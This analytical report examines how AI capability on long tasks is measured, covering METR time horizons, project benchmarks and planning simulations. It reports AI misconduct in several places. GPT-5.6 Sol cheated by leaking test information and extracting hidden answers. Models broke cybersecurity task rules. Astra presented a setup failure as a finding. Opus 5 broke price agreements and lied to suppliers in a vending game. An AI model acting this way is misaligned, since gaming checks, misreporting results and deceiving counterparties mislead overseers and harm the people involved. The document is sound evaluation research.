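Models can also recover from errors, which Ord's simple version rules out. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and found that in 12 of them the model kept repeating an action that did not work. Of 32 failed runs by OpenAI's later model o1, only two had this problem, although half ended because o1 gave up too early.

Retrying helps less when a model always solves some tasks and never solves others. If every attempt at a two-hour task had an independent 50% chance of success, three attempts would produce at least one success 88% of the time. With GPT-5's pattern of successes and failures, even unlimited attempts would leave about a third of such tasks unsolved.

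METR does not publish 99% horizons. To do so, it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could determine the result. If the scoring program wrongly rejects correct answers on one task in 50, a perfect model scores 98%. Kwa and colleagues also found a jump in success rates between tasks under a minute and longer ones, so a single smooth curve fits badly around the 19-second figure. An employer who needs 99% reliability should measure it directly on the tasks in question.

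### The trend is more certain than the level

Kwa and colleagues plotted each model's 50% horizon against its release date. The horizon rose from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to about 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. Over the whole period it doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The pace later increased, and by November 2026 accounts of METR's chart gave a doubling time of about four months (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

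Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of this trend more than any single model's horizon. If the tasks in the test happen to be easy for AI, every model's horizon will be too long, but the rate of growth between them will hardly change. A later reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, supports this. Under different assumptions about the human times, the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the normal spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

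A forecaster can tolerate an error of a factor of 2.3, because if the horizon doubles every four months, the error moves a predicted date by about five months. But a threshold depends on the length of the horizon itself. If a contract sets the threshold at 40 hours and the measured horizon is exactly 40 hours, an error of that size means the true horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

Equal steps on the chart may not be equal steps in difficulty either. Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models, fitting a flexible curve to the relationship between how long a task takes humans and how difficult it is for AI. Difficulty hardly rose between two minutes and 30 minutes, but rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Getting from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.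 They do not dispute the exponential growth, but their result makes "ten times the horizon" a poor description of how much a model has improved.

They also found that the curves predict unseen results better if all models share one value of β. METR's original method estimates β separately for each model, which makes differences in steepness between models look more certain than they are. The 80% and 99% horizons depend heavily on β, so a threshold that uses either also needs a margin for this uncertainty.

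### Why a time horizon is not human-equivalence

METR explicitly rejects the natural reading of "a time horizon of eight hours" as "can do whatever a person does in a working day", and its own data show why.

A horizon measures a model against a set success rate, usually 50%, rather than people's success rate. In the 2025 study, skilled professionals failed 49% of their attempts at the longer tasks, so a model that succeeds half the time on such tasks may be closer to parity than its success rate suggests. The measured task length also excludes failed attempts. If one person finishes a task in three hours and three others give up after eight, METR normally counts it as a three-hour task, although the other three needed longer or could not do it at all. When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, the horizons rose by 28% to 47%.

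Both points work in the AI's favor, but they do not show that it equals people. To show that, an evaluator would have to record how often people succeed at tasks of each length under the same time limits, fit a curve to their results too, and test whether the model's curve stays within an equivalence margin of theirs. Kwa and colleagues mention a proposal by the AI researcher Richard Ngo that compares AI with people directly. Ngo defines a "one-month AGI" as a system that outperforms most knowledgeable people when they have a month for each task. Kwa and colleagues note that their forecasts concern a one-month horizon on software tasks, which is a weaker condition.

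The people METR timed were also new to the work, like freelancers or new employees, while a company usually wants to compare the AI with the person who already does the job. Kwa and colleagues examined this difference using real changes to METR's own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The AI's results fitted the contractors' times and were worse than the maintainers' times would have predicted. If the same ratio held elsewhere, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours of work by an experienced insider, such as an accountant who has closed the same company's books for six years.

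The ratio comes from a small set of tasks in one organization, so it should not be used as a general conversion rate. It does show that anyone setting a threshold in hours has to specify whose hours they mean. A task that takes a temporary bookkeeper a week could take the company's own bookkeeper an afternoon.

### How far the tasks resemble real work

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with clear criteria that a program can check, but few jobs are like that. In *Against the METR graph*, the writer Nathan Witkin lists features of real work that the tasks mostly lack, including other people to deal with, scarce resources and mistakes with serious consequences. He concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. He also calls the group of people METR timed "exceedingly small" and biased.

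His criticism of the tasks is well founded, and METR accepts most of it. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the model is working. Among tasks of equal length, models did worse on the messier ones. METR later found that models also did substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole than when an automatic check scored it.

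Kwa and colleagues found that models improved at a similar rate on the messier and the cleaner tasks. That is evidence that progress on the benchmark carries over to some harder conditions, even though models' time horizons are shorter on the messier tasks. But a program could score even the messier tasks, so the finding may not extend to work with no agreed right answer.

Most of the people METR timed had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, but this is a weaker objection to the sample than it seems. If they were faster than ordinary engineers, METR would have underestimated both the length of the tasks and the AI's horizons. ErnestScribbler raises, but could not test, the more troublesome possibility that METR assigned stronger people to harder tasks. The longest tasks would then look too short compared with the rest, and the chart would understate the rate of growth.

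Horizons also vary between fields. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains but very different horizon lengths, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A 12-hour horizon in software therefore doesn't predict performance on the month-end close in accounting, where Benchek and colleagues found that the best models seldom got a whole task right. Even within AI research, real company work gives lower figures than the benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam puts the 80% horizons at Google and OpenAI at about 9 and 16 minutes respectively.

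### Running out of long tasks

To find the point where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model can do and tasks that it cannot. By 2026 it had few of the second kind. Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026) expanded the collection from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Claude Opus 4.6 then solved some of the hardest tasks. Its estimated time horizon was 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes METR's David Rein warning readers to take the description "extremely noisy" literally.

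A rough calculation shows why the interval is so wide. Suppose METR had tested the model on only the 31 long tasks and it had solved half of them. The 95% margin of error on that success rate would be about 18 percentage points either way. In the worked example, the success rate near 50% falls by only about 10 points each time the task length doubles, so 18 points correspond to 1.7 doublings. The true horizon could then differ from the estimate by a factor of 3.3 in either direction. METR's actual fit uses all the tasks, but the short ones add little information about a model that solves nearly all of them.

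Running the same 31 tasks more times would not help much, because a model tends to get the same ones right or wrong each time. METR needs more tasks, but long ones are expensive to build and to time. According to Nguyen and Fithian, Time Horizon 1.1 used expert estimates instead of measured times for 29% of its tasks, compared with 12% in the original study.

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The worked example's 33% chance of success on a 40-hour project is beyond this limit, as is any claim based on the same tasks that a model can complete a month's work.

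### One model with three time horizons

Cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol created a different problem, because the estimate of the model's horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the runs in which it cheated. In its June 2026 report on the model, METR (2026) defined cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests its answer had to pass. In another, it extracted concealed source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same simple harness.

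| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Leaving out the cheating runs made the estimate this imprecise because it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

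Each treatment measures something slightly different. Counting cheating as failure is right for a claim that a system can replace a person, since an employer who asked for a reconciliation and got figures copied from last month's answer has not received the work. But this may understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved the task honestly if no shortcut had been available. Counting cheating as success credits the model with solving tasks that it bypassed. Finding a shortcut is evidence of ability for some purposes, such as judging how well a model can break into systems, but it should not count toward a software horizon.

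A better remedy is to close the loophole and run the task again. This takes time, and a capable model may find another loophole. METR also believes that the wording of the instructions and the prompts in the harness affect how often a model cheats. Two evaluators could therefore measure different horizons for the same model if one told the model more clearly what it was not allowed to do.

METR judged Sol's ability from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and from the long-term trend in AI progress. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing systems at software and research tasks. This inference is reasonable, but the time horizon contributed little to it, and a trend is weakest as evidence when the question is whether a new model has departed from it.

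### The update of November 2026

METR published a new set of measurements on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present evidence on public models' ability to speed up AI research. They also describe these capabilities in the full title as "getting harder to measure". The new collection includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than the earlier ones, according to Newsroom America's summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Some of the new tasks require judgment, and models did worse on those than on coding.

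The exponential trend continued on the tasks with checkable answers. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are rounded and second-hand, and the wide intervals around earlier estimates are another reason not to treat "a week" as a precise measurement.

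If both figures are right and the pace holds, the 50% horizon will reach a working month of 167 hours after about two more doublings, in mid-2027. Kwa and colleagues' central estimate in 2025 was mid-2029, though they noted that the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 would put the date in 2027 or even late 2026. The arithmetic assumes that difficulty increases as much between week-long and month-long tasks as it does between tasks of about a day and week-long ones. The flat region that Nguyen and Fithian found between two and 30 minutes suggests that such steps may not be equal.

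Human completion times are also harder to measure for longer tasks. If people succeed about half the time, METR would need roughly eight attempts at a 40-hour task to get four successful times. That is 320 hours of skilled work if each attempt takes the full 40 hours. Thirty such tasks would require 9,600 hours, nearly four times the human effort behind the 2025 study. An alternative is to ask experts to estimate how long a task would take.

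Estimating how long tasks take people, instead of timing them, can distort the results. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems with estimated times, the horizon doubled about every 70 days. On METR's own tasks, the doubling time for models from 2024 was 143 days. One likely cause of the difference was that the estimates were too low for the easiest problems, which made early models look weaker and progress look faster. Estimates that are too high for the longest tasks would also distort the results. If experts guessed 40 hours for tasks that a skilled person could finish in 20, a model that could only just complete those tasks would have a measured horizon roughly twice its true one.

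## Testing whole projects

Even a 40-hour task in a time-horizon test normally comes with complete instructions and a program that checks the answer. Suppose instead that a company that wants a loan asks its accountant to "get the books ready for the bank" by the end of the quarter. She has to find out which years the bank wants to see, in what form, and whether a draft will do. She has to keep track of her decisions for weeks, because a cost she reclassifies in week one changes a tax figure in week three. She will make mistakes and has to find them before other figures depend on them. Finally, the bank has to accept her work.

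Most tests of long work score only the finished product. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) objects that such a score doesn't show whether a system can track dependencies across hundreds of sub-tasks, recover from unexpected failures or learn from what it did earlier. That information matters to a researcher who wants to know why a system failed, but an employer deciding whether the system can replace someone cares mainly about the product.

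### Freelance commissions

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, including animated advertisements, architectural plans, product designs and video games. Each comes with a written brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work. The projects took the freelancers a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9 hours.

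Three people compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects they accept. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed marking schemes, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards.

In October 2025, the best system, an agent called Manus, had a rate of 2.5%. Many failures were basic. About 18% of deliverables had corrupted files or similar technical faults, and 36% were incomplete, such as an eight-second video where the client had asked for eight minutes. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports later rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The last figure is 38 of 240 projects, which gives a 95% interval of about 12%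 to 21% from sampling error alone.

Better models account for only part of this increase. The newer systems had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticized the first one's work until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. Epoch AI had judged in *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* that the first round probably didn't elicit the models' full ability, so the 2.5% probably understates what the models of 2025 could do.

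Mazeika and colleagues report that judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of good judging than it sounds, because nearly every project failed. Two judges who each accepted a random 3% of projects would agree 94% of the time. The researchers also audited every apparent success, which can catch projects that were wrongly accepted but not those wrongly rejected. Judges spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each verdict, which is enough to notice a childish drawing but perhaps not a wrong measurement in a floor plan.

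An automation rate of 100% is not the human level either. The professional's version sets the standard, so it cannot fail. To find out how often people meet that standard, testers would have to commission a second freelancer for each project and judge the new work the same way. The index also leaves out projects that require talking to the client or working in a team, so it would not cover the accountant's phone call to the bank.

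### Eight hours in a simulated office

Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, instead chose the tasks in *GDPx* from fields where the strongest models bring the highest returns. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from these fields. The test lists 206 tasks from 14 partner companies and covers 11 fields, including chip design, cybersecurity, law and finance. It leaves out government, real estate and insurance.

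A model can normally run for up to eight hours on a task. This limit does not measure how long the job would take a person. Under30CEO describes a finance task in which a fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the model must find the relevant facts in about 2,000 files.

At the launch on 2 November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 12%, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*. Carbon cost about $16 per task, and the other two cost more than $50. On 26 November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) put the newer GPT-6.2 Astra in first place.

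SemiAnalysis says that safety filters lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in cybersecurity, biology and alignment (work on making AI systems behave as intended). Without those three fields, Astra comes first. But the filters can't explain most of the shortfall. Every field counts equally, so even if Opus 5.5 had scored zero in all three, its average in the other eight would be only 16.5%.

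Every model scored zero in law, and only Carbon scored above zero in finance. If the tasks are spread evenly, each field has about 19 tasks. A system that fails all 19 could still have a true success rate of up to about 15%, so a zero doesn't rule out occasional success. Some of the models' behavior would also trouble a client more than a low score. Tamindir reports that the models broke at least one of the task's rules in 196 of 200 cybersecurity trials.

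The partners that built the tasks sell training data to AI companies. They know the fields, and SemiAnalysis says it accepted only partners whose work passed its checks the first time. But a vendor benefits if models still do badly on a respected test in its field, and a developer that buys similar material from the same vendor may train on tasks very close to those in the test. An evaluator using the score in a contract should ask which developers have bought data from which partners.

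### Projects that a program can mark

For *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) asked more than 250 specialists for projects that had taken them days or weeks. The collection has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, but 323 of the tasks were still awaiting final checks when the paper appeared. Only 150 tasks are public, to limit contamination.

A program marks the result by comparing it with the specialist's own work or checking set milestones, which restricts the projects that can be included. Rebuilding an existing video game qualifies because software can compare the maps and characters with the original. "Design an RPG game with monsters" is excluded because there is nothing to compare the result with. A contributor must also specify the input files, the software, the expected product and the way to evaluate it, so somebody has already decided what the client wants before a model starts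 the project.

In June 2026, nearly every system failed the hardest projects. The best combination, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness, passed under 10% of the hardest tier and fewer than half of the easiest. It scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, an older test of command-line work. Several stronger models have come out since, so the June scores are a poor guide to the best systems at the end of the year.

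Tests with fully specified tasks can miss a serious weakness in understanding what the user wants. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what its user wanted. This is one reviewer's judgment, not a measurement.

### A successful port and two rejected studies

Single cases can look quite different from the benchmarks. In 2026, AI agents ported Bun, a program for running JavaScript. A port rewrites a working program for another language or system. This one covered 535,496 lines of code and took 11 days under one engineer's supervision. According to Business Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude Opus 5.5, its new lower cost AI model*, Anthropic reports that an early tester of the model finished a 680,000-line migration in less than a day. The company estimates that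 a team might have needed several weeks.

These projects would all take people a long time, and the Bun port is good evidence that agents can keep a very large job consistent. But the job suited agents unusually well. The old program fully specifies what the new one must do, and developers can run both versions on the same tests to find differences. An engineer was also there to make decisions and correct the agents. Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, has a commercial interest in the result because it sells coding agents, and companies seldom publicize the ports they abandon.

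In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 a less definite goal, which was to investigate the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents completed all the engineering, but the original authors rejected the results of both projects. People who have spent months on a question are expert judges of an answer to it, though they may be attached to their own approach. Two projects are also a very small sample, since a system that satisfied the authors half the time would fail both a quarter of the time.

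Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, found the same division in its own work. It gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Yet Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

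Working software can still produce a worthless result. Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A program that checked only whether the software ran as written would have passed the project.

The choice of tasks also affects the result. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Removing such tasks is sensible for tracking progress, but it makes a finding that AI failed every task less striking.

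### OpenAI's own research tasks

OpenAI records how often its agents succeed at research tasks inside the company. Researchers wanted these tasks done for their own work, so the tasks involve the vague requests and faulty tools that benchmark designers remove. The earlier figure, that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided, comes from these records.

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses the records to argue that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do. He puts the 80% horizon of OpenAI's agents at about 16 minutes. Estimates that convert a model's general capability score into a METR time horizon are 33 times higher. He also finds that the agents' 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than expected from the benchmark trend, and concludes that the gap is widening.

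The comparison has several weak points. Those estimates assume that a rule fitted to earlier models also holds for newer ones. The longest 80% horizon measured by METR on Naam's chart was four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times OpenAI's figure. Part of that gap exists because METR times newcomers to the code, who take several times as long as its maintainers. Naam mentions a difference of up to tenfold and says that METR and the forecasters knew about it.

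An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. In the earlier example, a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes. Suppose 15% of requests are impossible or too vague for anyone to complete. To succeed on 80% of all requests, the model must then succeed on 94% of the reasonable ones (0.80 / 0.85 = 0.94). On the same curve, it reaches that rate only on tasks of about seven minutes. The 80% horizon therefore falls by a factor of ten, while the 50% horizon falls only from 12 hours to 6.6. Naam adjusts OpenAI's figure for such requests, but the result depends heavily on the size of the adjustment.

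At the 50% level, the two kinds of evidence are much closer. A curve of METR's form through OpenAI's 46% and Naam's 16 minutes reaches 50% at a little over two hours. That is within the 40 minutes to 2.4 hours of an insider's time estimated earlier for a 12-hour METR horizon. The check is rough, since Naam adjusted his figure and the 46% is OpenAI's own, but it gives no reason to think either side measured badly.

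Slow growth in the records is also hard to interpret. Researchers give agents harder work as the agents improve, so the success rate may stay level even though the agents are better. Naam's case is strongest as a warning to employers, because a person who delegates quarter-hour jobs and still gets one failure in five has to check everything, however well the agents score on the benchmark.

### How the results fit together

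The Bun port and the rejected studies don't contradict each other, because long projects can be difficult in different ways. Suppose the bank project has 20 steps, any of which can ruin it, and a system gets each one right 95% of the time. It will finish 36% of such projects. If an engineer or an automatic test catches four in five errors and the system repairs them, the success rate per step rises to 99% and the system will finish 82%. A port has such checks at nearly every step, but open-ended research has few, and the system has to judge for itself whether an odd result is a discovery or an error.

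Success also depends on the kind of work. On METR's software tasks, success clearly falls as tasks get longer, but on the Remote Labor Index it does not. The Center for AI Safety explains that current models can't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music or playtesting a game, but take minutes to do some coding and digital art that takes people hours. Length can still make work harder within each field, but the overall trend will be flat if many of the short projects are in fields where AI is weak.

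The result also depends on the pass mark. At Epoch, the same work met 65% of the criteria, yet every piece was sent back. The share of criteria met is the relevant measure for a buyer who plans to have staff finish the work, while the share of work accepted is the relevant one for a buyer who plans to replace the staff.

### The price of a verdict

Suppose a contract requires a system to complete 95% of month-long projects, and the parties want 95% confidence that it does. If the true rate were only 95%, the chance of 59 successes in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. A test that allows no failures therefore needs 59 projects. A system that exceeds the requirement could still easily fail this test. Allowing a few failures reduces that risk but requires more projects.

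| Failures allowed | Projects needed | Chance that a system with a true rate of 99% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |
| 3 | 153 | 93% |

Rejecting a bad system takes far fewer projects. If its true success rate is 80%, the first failure will come on average at the fifth project, and under the strictest version the testers can stop there.

A reliability test needs people only to check the work, but checking is expensive. In the GDPval study by Patwardhan and colleagues, grading a task took about 27% as long as doing it. At that ratio, checking 59 projects of 160 hours each would take about 2,500 hours, or $250,000 at $100 an hour.

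A claim of human-equivalence also requires people to do the projects. Having three people each complete 30 month-long projects would take about 14,400 hours of work and cost $1.4 million. Three attempts per project give some idea of how much human results vary, but 30 projects are too few to measure a system's success rate precisely. A system that succeeded on 15 of them could have a true success rate anywhere from 33% to 67%. The accounting threshold set out earlier requires 300 tasks. If each took a month, one human attempt at each would cost $4.8 million.

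*SkillHorizon* (2026) illustrates how larger samples make scores more precise. It builds long tasks by combining skills, and Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 42.6% of 500 such tasks in finance operations. When the researchers repeatedly drew samples of 50, balanced across types of task, the middle 90% of scores ran from 36% to 48%. With samples of 300, the range was 41% to 44.3%. This second range understates the uncertainty because each sample contained most of the 500 tasks. For 300 new tasks drawn at random, the range would extend nearly five points on either side of the score.

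Time is as much of an obstacle as money. A person needs three months to complete three projects that each take a month, and GDPx had a new leader 24 days after its launch. By the end of the test, the developer may have replaced or withdrawn the model. Evaluators can reduce this problem by collecting the human results first, keeping the projects private, and running each new model on the same set. For the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues did this cheaply by buying existing work from freelancers for an average of $41 per project. The finished collection represents work worth about $144,000. This method leaves no record of human failure, because freelancers sell work that they completed. A stored baseline also becomes outdated, because the people in it used the software available at the time.

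Using AI to check the work would cut the cost further, but it has not worked well so far. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the index and set its strictness to match human judges on older models. On GPT-5.5, which was not used to set the strictness, the automated judge accepted 17.9% of projects, while human judges accepted 6.3%. For Opus 4.8, the rates were 18.8% and 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had supplied an attractive picture from an image generator in place of a rendering of its crude 3D model. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program and inspect it, which current AI systems do poorly. The automated judge ranked the AI models in roughly the right order, so it could be useful for choosing between two systems.

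### Cheaper substitutes

Milestones give credit for parts of a project. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of tests for long tasks, argues that a pass or fail becomes less informative as tasks get longer, since two systems that both fail may have completed very different amounts of the work. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) therefore awards partial credit on 46 long tasks, and counts a task as passed only if the system earns at least 95% of the credit. Partial credit is weak evidence of whether a client would accept the result, and a system can earn it for the easy parts. In the bank project, a system might collect the statements, format the schedules and reconcile the accounts, then get the loan-relevant figure wrong. Fixed milestones can also penalize a system that reaches a good result by an unexpected route.

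Evaluators can instead sample stages of a project. They have a person do the project up to some point, hand it to the system for a day, and check that day's work. Testing 59 one-day stages would cover only 472 hours of work, compared with 9,440 for 59 month-long projects. But each stage begins from a correct position, so the system never has to work from its own earlier mistakes. If a system closes the books correctly in 97% of single months, it would have a 69% chance of a correct year, assuming that a mistake in one month does not make the next harder. A test of separate months, each starting from clean books, would have missed the decline that Penrose Labs found over a year of bookkeeping.

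Records of real use, like OpenAI's, cost little because the work is happening anyway, and they are the only one of these substitutes that keeps the unclear brief. But they give no control over which tasks the system gets. Staff may give it only the jobs they expect it to manage, or finish a poor result themselves without marking it as a failure. Usually nobody does the same job without AI, so there is no human result for comparison. An employer could fix part of this by randomly assigning incoming projects to the system or to staff for a few months, with the same people checking both, as long as a failed project would do no lasting harm.

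## Testing strategic planning

Strategic planning means choosing goals and dividing limited resources over time when feedback is late and events or rivals are unpredictable. A system can be good at carrying out long tasks and still be bad at strategic planning. For example, an accountant who gets a company's books ready for a bank is carrying out a long task, while the owner who decided to ask for the loan was planning. She could have sold a warehouse, postponed a new product or borrowed less, and she may not know for years whether she chose well.

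METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a gap of this kind. AI agents could recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, a task that would take people weeks, but they were significantly weaker on challenges that required strategic judgment, stealth or a sense of what an adversary would do. Planning is hard largely because of features that Witkin found missing from METR's time-horizon tasks, such as rivals, scarce resources and mistakes with serious consequences. A long time horizon is therefore weak evidence that a system can plan.

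Tests of planning differ in how much they leave for the system to decide.

| Kind of test | What the system decides | What the evaluator has already decided |
|---|---|---|
| Running a business | What to sell, at what price, and when to spend | That the goal is money |
| Competing with rivals | When to cooperate and when to attack | The rules and what counts as winning |
| Choosing experiments | Which ideas to try and when to drop one | The research problem and how to score it |
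| Proposing or judging research | What is worth investigating | Only the general subject |

### Running a business

In 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a modern Turing test in which an AI gets $100,000 and tries to turn it into $1 million. The goal is clear, and an accountant can check the result. The system would have to find a product, negotiate with suppliers, advertise, and decide when to abandon a bad idea.

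But a gambler who bets at fair odds until she has either $1 million or nothing will pass one time in ten. A developer who ran ten systems that gambled this way would have a 65% chance of at least one success to announce. Three successes in five attempts would be much better evidence, because luck alone would produce that less than 1% of the time. Even that would show only that the system beats gambling. To call it equal to people, an evaluator would also need to know how often human traders succeed with the same money and time. A fixed target also encourages recklessness, since a system that safely doubled its money every time would always fail.

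Simulations make repeated attempts practical. In Vending-Bench 2, built by the AI safety company Andon Labs, a model runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year. It orders stock, sets prices, pays daily fees and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to exploit it. The main score is the average of five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

People have seldom played the same game as the models. Aigazine's *Kimi K2 model takes lead on VendingBench as top opensource performer* describes an earlier Vending-Bench chart in which Kimi K2 Thinking passed the line for human performance. If that line comes from one person's single attempt, it is too little evidence for a human baseline.

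Real shops have done worse than simulated ones. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) reports that a San Francisco shop run by an AI lost $62,000 in its first four months. The figure is second-hand. Even if it is exact, it is hard to interpret, because many new shops lose money at first and no person ran an identical shop for comparison. Huxiu also reports that the AI fell behind on the rent and approved requests for leave without considering the consequences. These mistakes are more informative than the loss, because a competent manager would avoid them even if the shop had few customers.

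In an earlier trial, Project Vend, Andon Labs and Anthropic had a model run a small shop. The model could research suppliers, set prices and manage stock, but the first phase lost money because errors and exploitable discounts added up, according to IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026). The second phase went better, but the developers had introduced a newer model, new instructions, more tools and extra roles all at once, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from better planning by the model.

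### Competing with rivals

Planning against rivals is harder than planning for a shop with no competitors, because the best plan depends on what the rivals will do next. Classic board games test only part of this difficulty. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human Go players, but in Go both players can see the whole board, neither can make deals, and the rules define what counts as winning.

In the summer of 2026, Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 run competing vending machines for a simulated year. The models could email one another under pseudonyms. Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) calls the same sum a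 profit, which would exclude any money the model started with. It also reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, far more than the other models, and lied to suppliers.

This is a kind of planning, because Opus 5 let its rivals keep their prices high while it secretly lowered its own. But as with cheating on METR's tasks, an evaluator should not count it as evidence that the system can replace a manager. A manager's price-fixing agreement could get the company taken to court, even if the manager meant to break it.

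The balance is also of little use for comparing the model with people, because every player was an AI. Earnings depend on the opponents, since a model that profits by breaking promises will earn less from opponents who have stopped believing it. To compare the model with people, the evaluator could run games with the same two opponents and the same sequence of customers and supply problems, putting the model in the third seat for some games and a person in it for others. The difference in earnings would then reflect whether the model or a person was playing.

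### Choosing experiments

A researcher with limited computing time also has to plan, deciding which experiment to run, what to conclude from it, and whether to pursue the idea or try another. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests this skill separately from programming. The system under test, called the Researcher, describes experiments in words. A second AI, the Coder, writes the code, runs it and reports the results without offering advice. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, and it isn't told whether it is working for a person or a model.

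There are eight private AI research tasks, such as training a language model or predicting which answers people will prefer. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip, within a limit of 120 hours overall. After each experiment, the Researcher sees a score on practice data. The final result comes from test data that it never sees.

Jaffe and Sherburn published one example that is not in the benchmark. The Researcher must choose 500 million tokens (words or parts of words) of training text from a pool of about five billion in nine languages. The pool contains 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin but only 12 million of Zulu, and each language counts equally in the score. An equal split would give every language about 55 million tokens, so the model would train on the Zulu text more than four times. The Researcher must decide whether that repetition is worthwhile, which pages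 are rubbish, and how much of its 40 hours to spend finding out.

The human baseline comes from 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They were paid to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before starting, and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline for that task.

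The main measure is the **compute multiplier**. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. The second measure compares only the final scores, on a scale where a deliberately weak solution gets 0 and the best expert gets 1.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |
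| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
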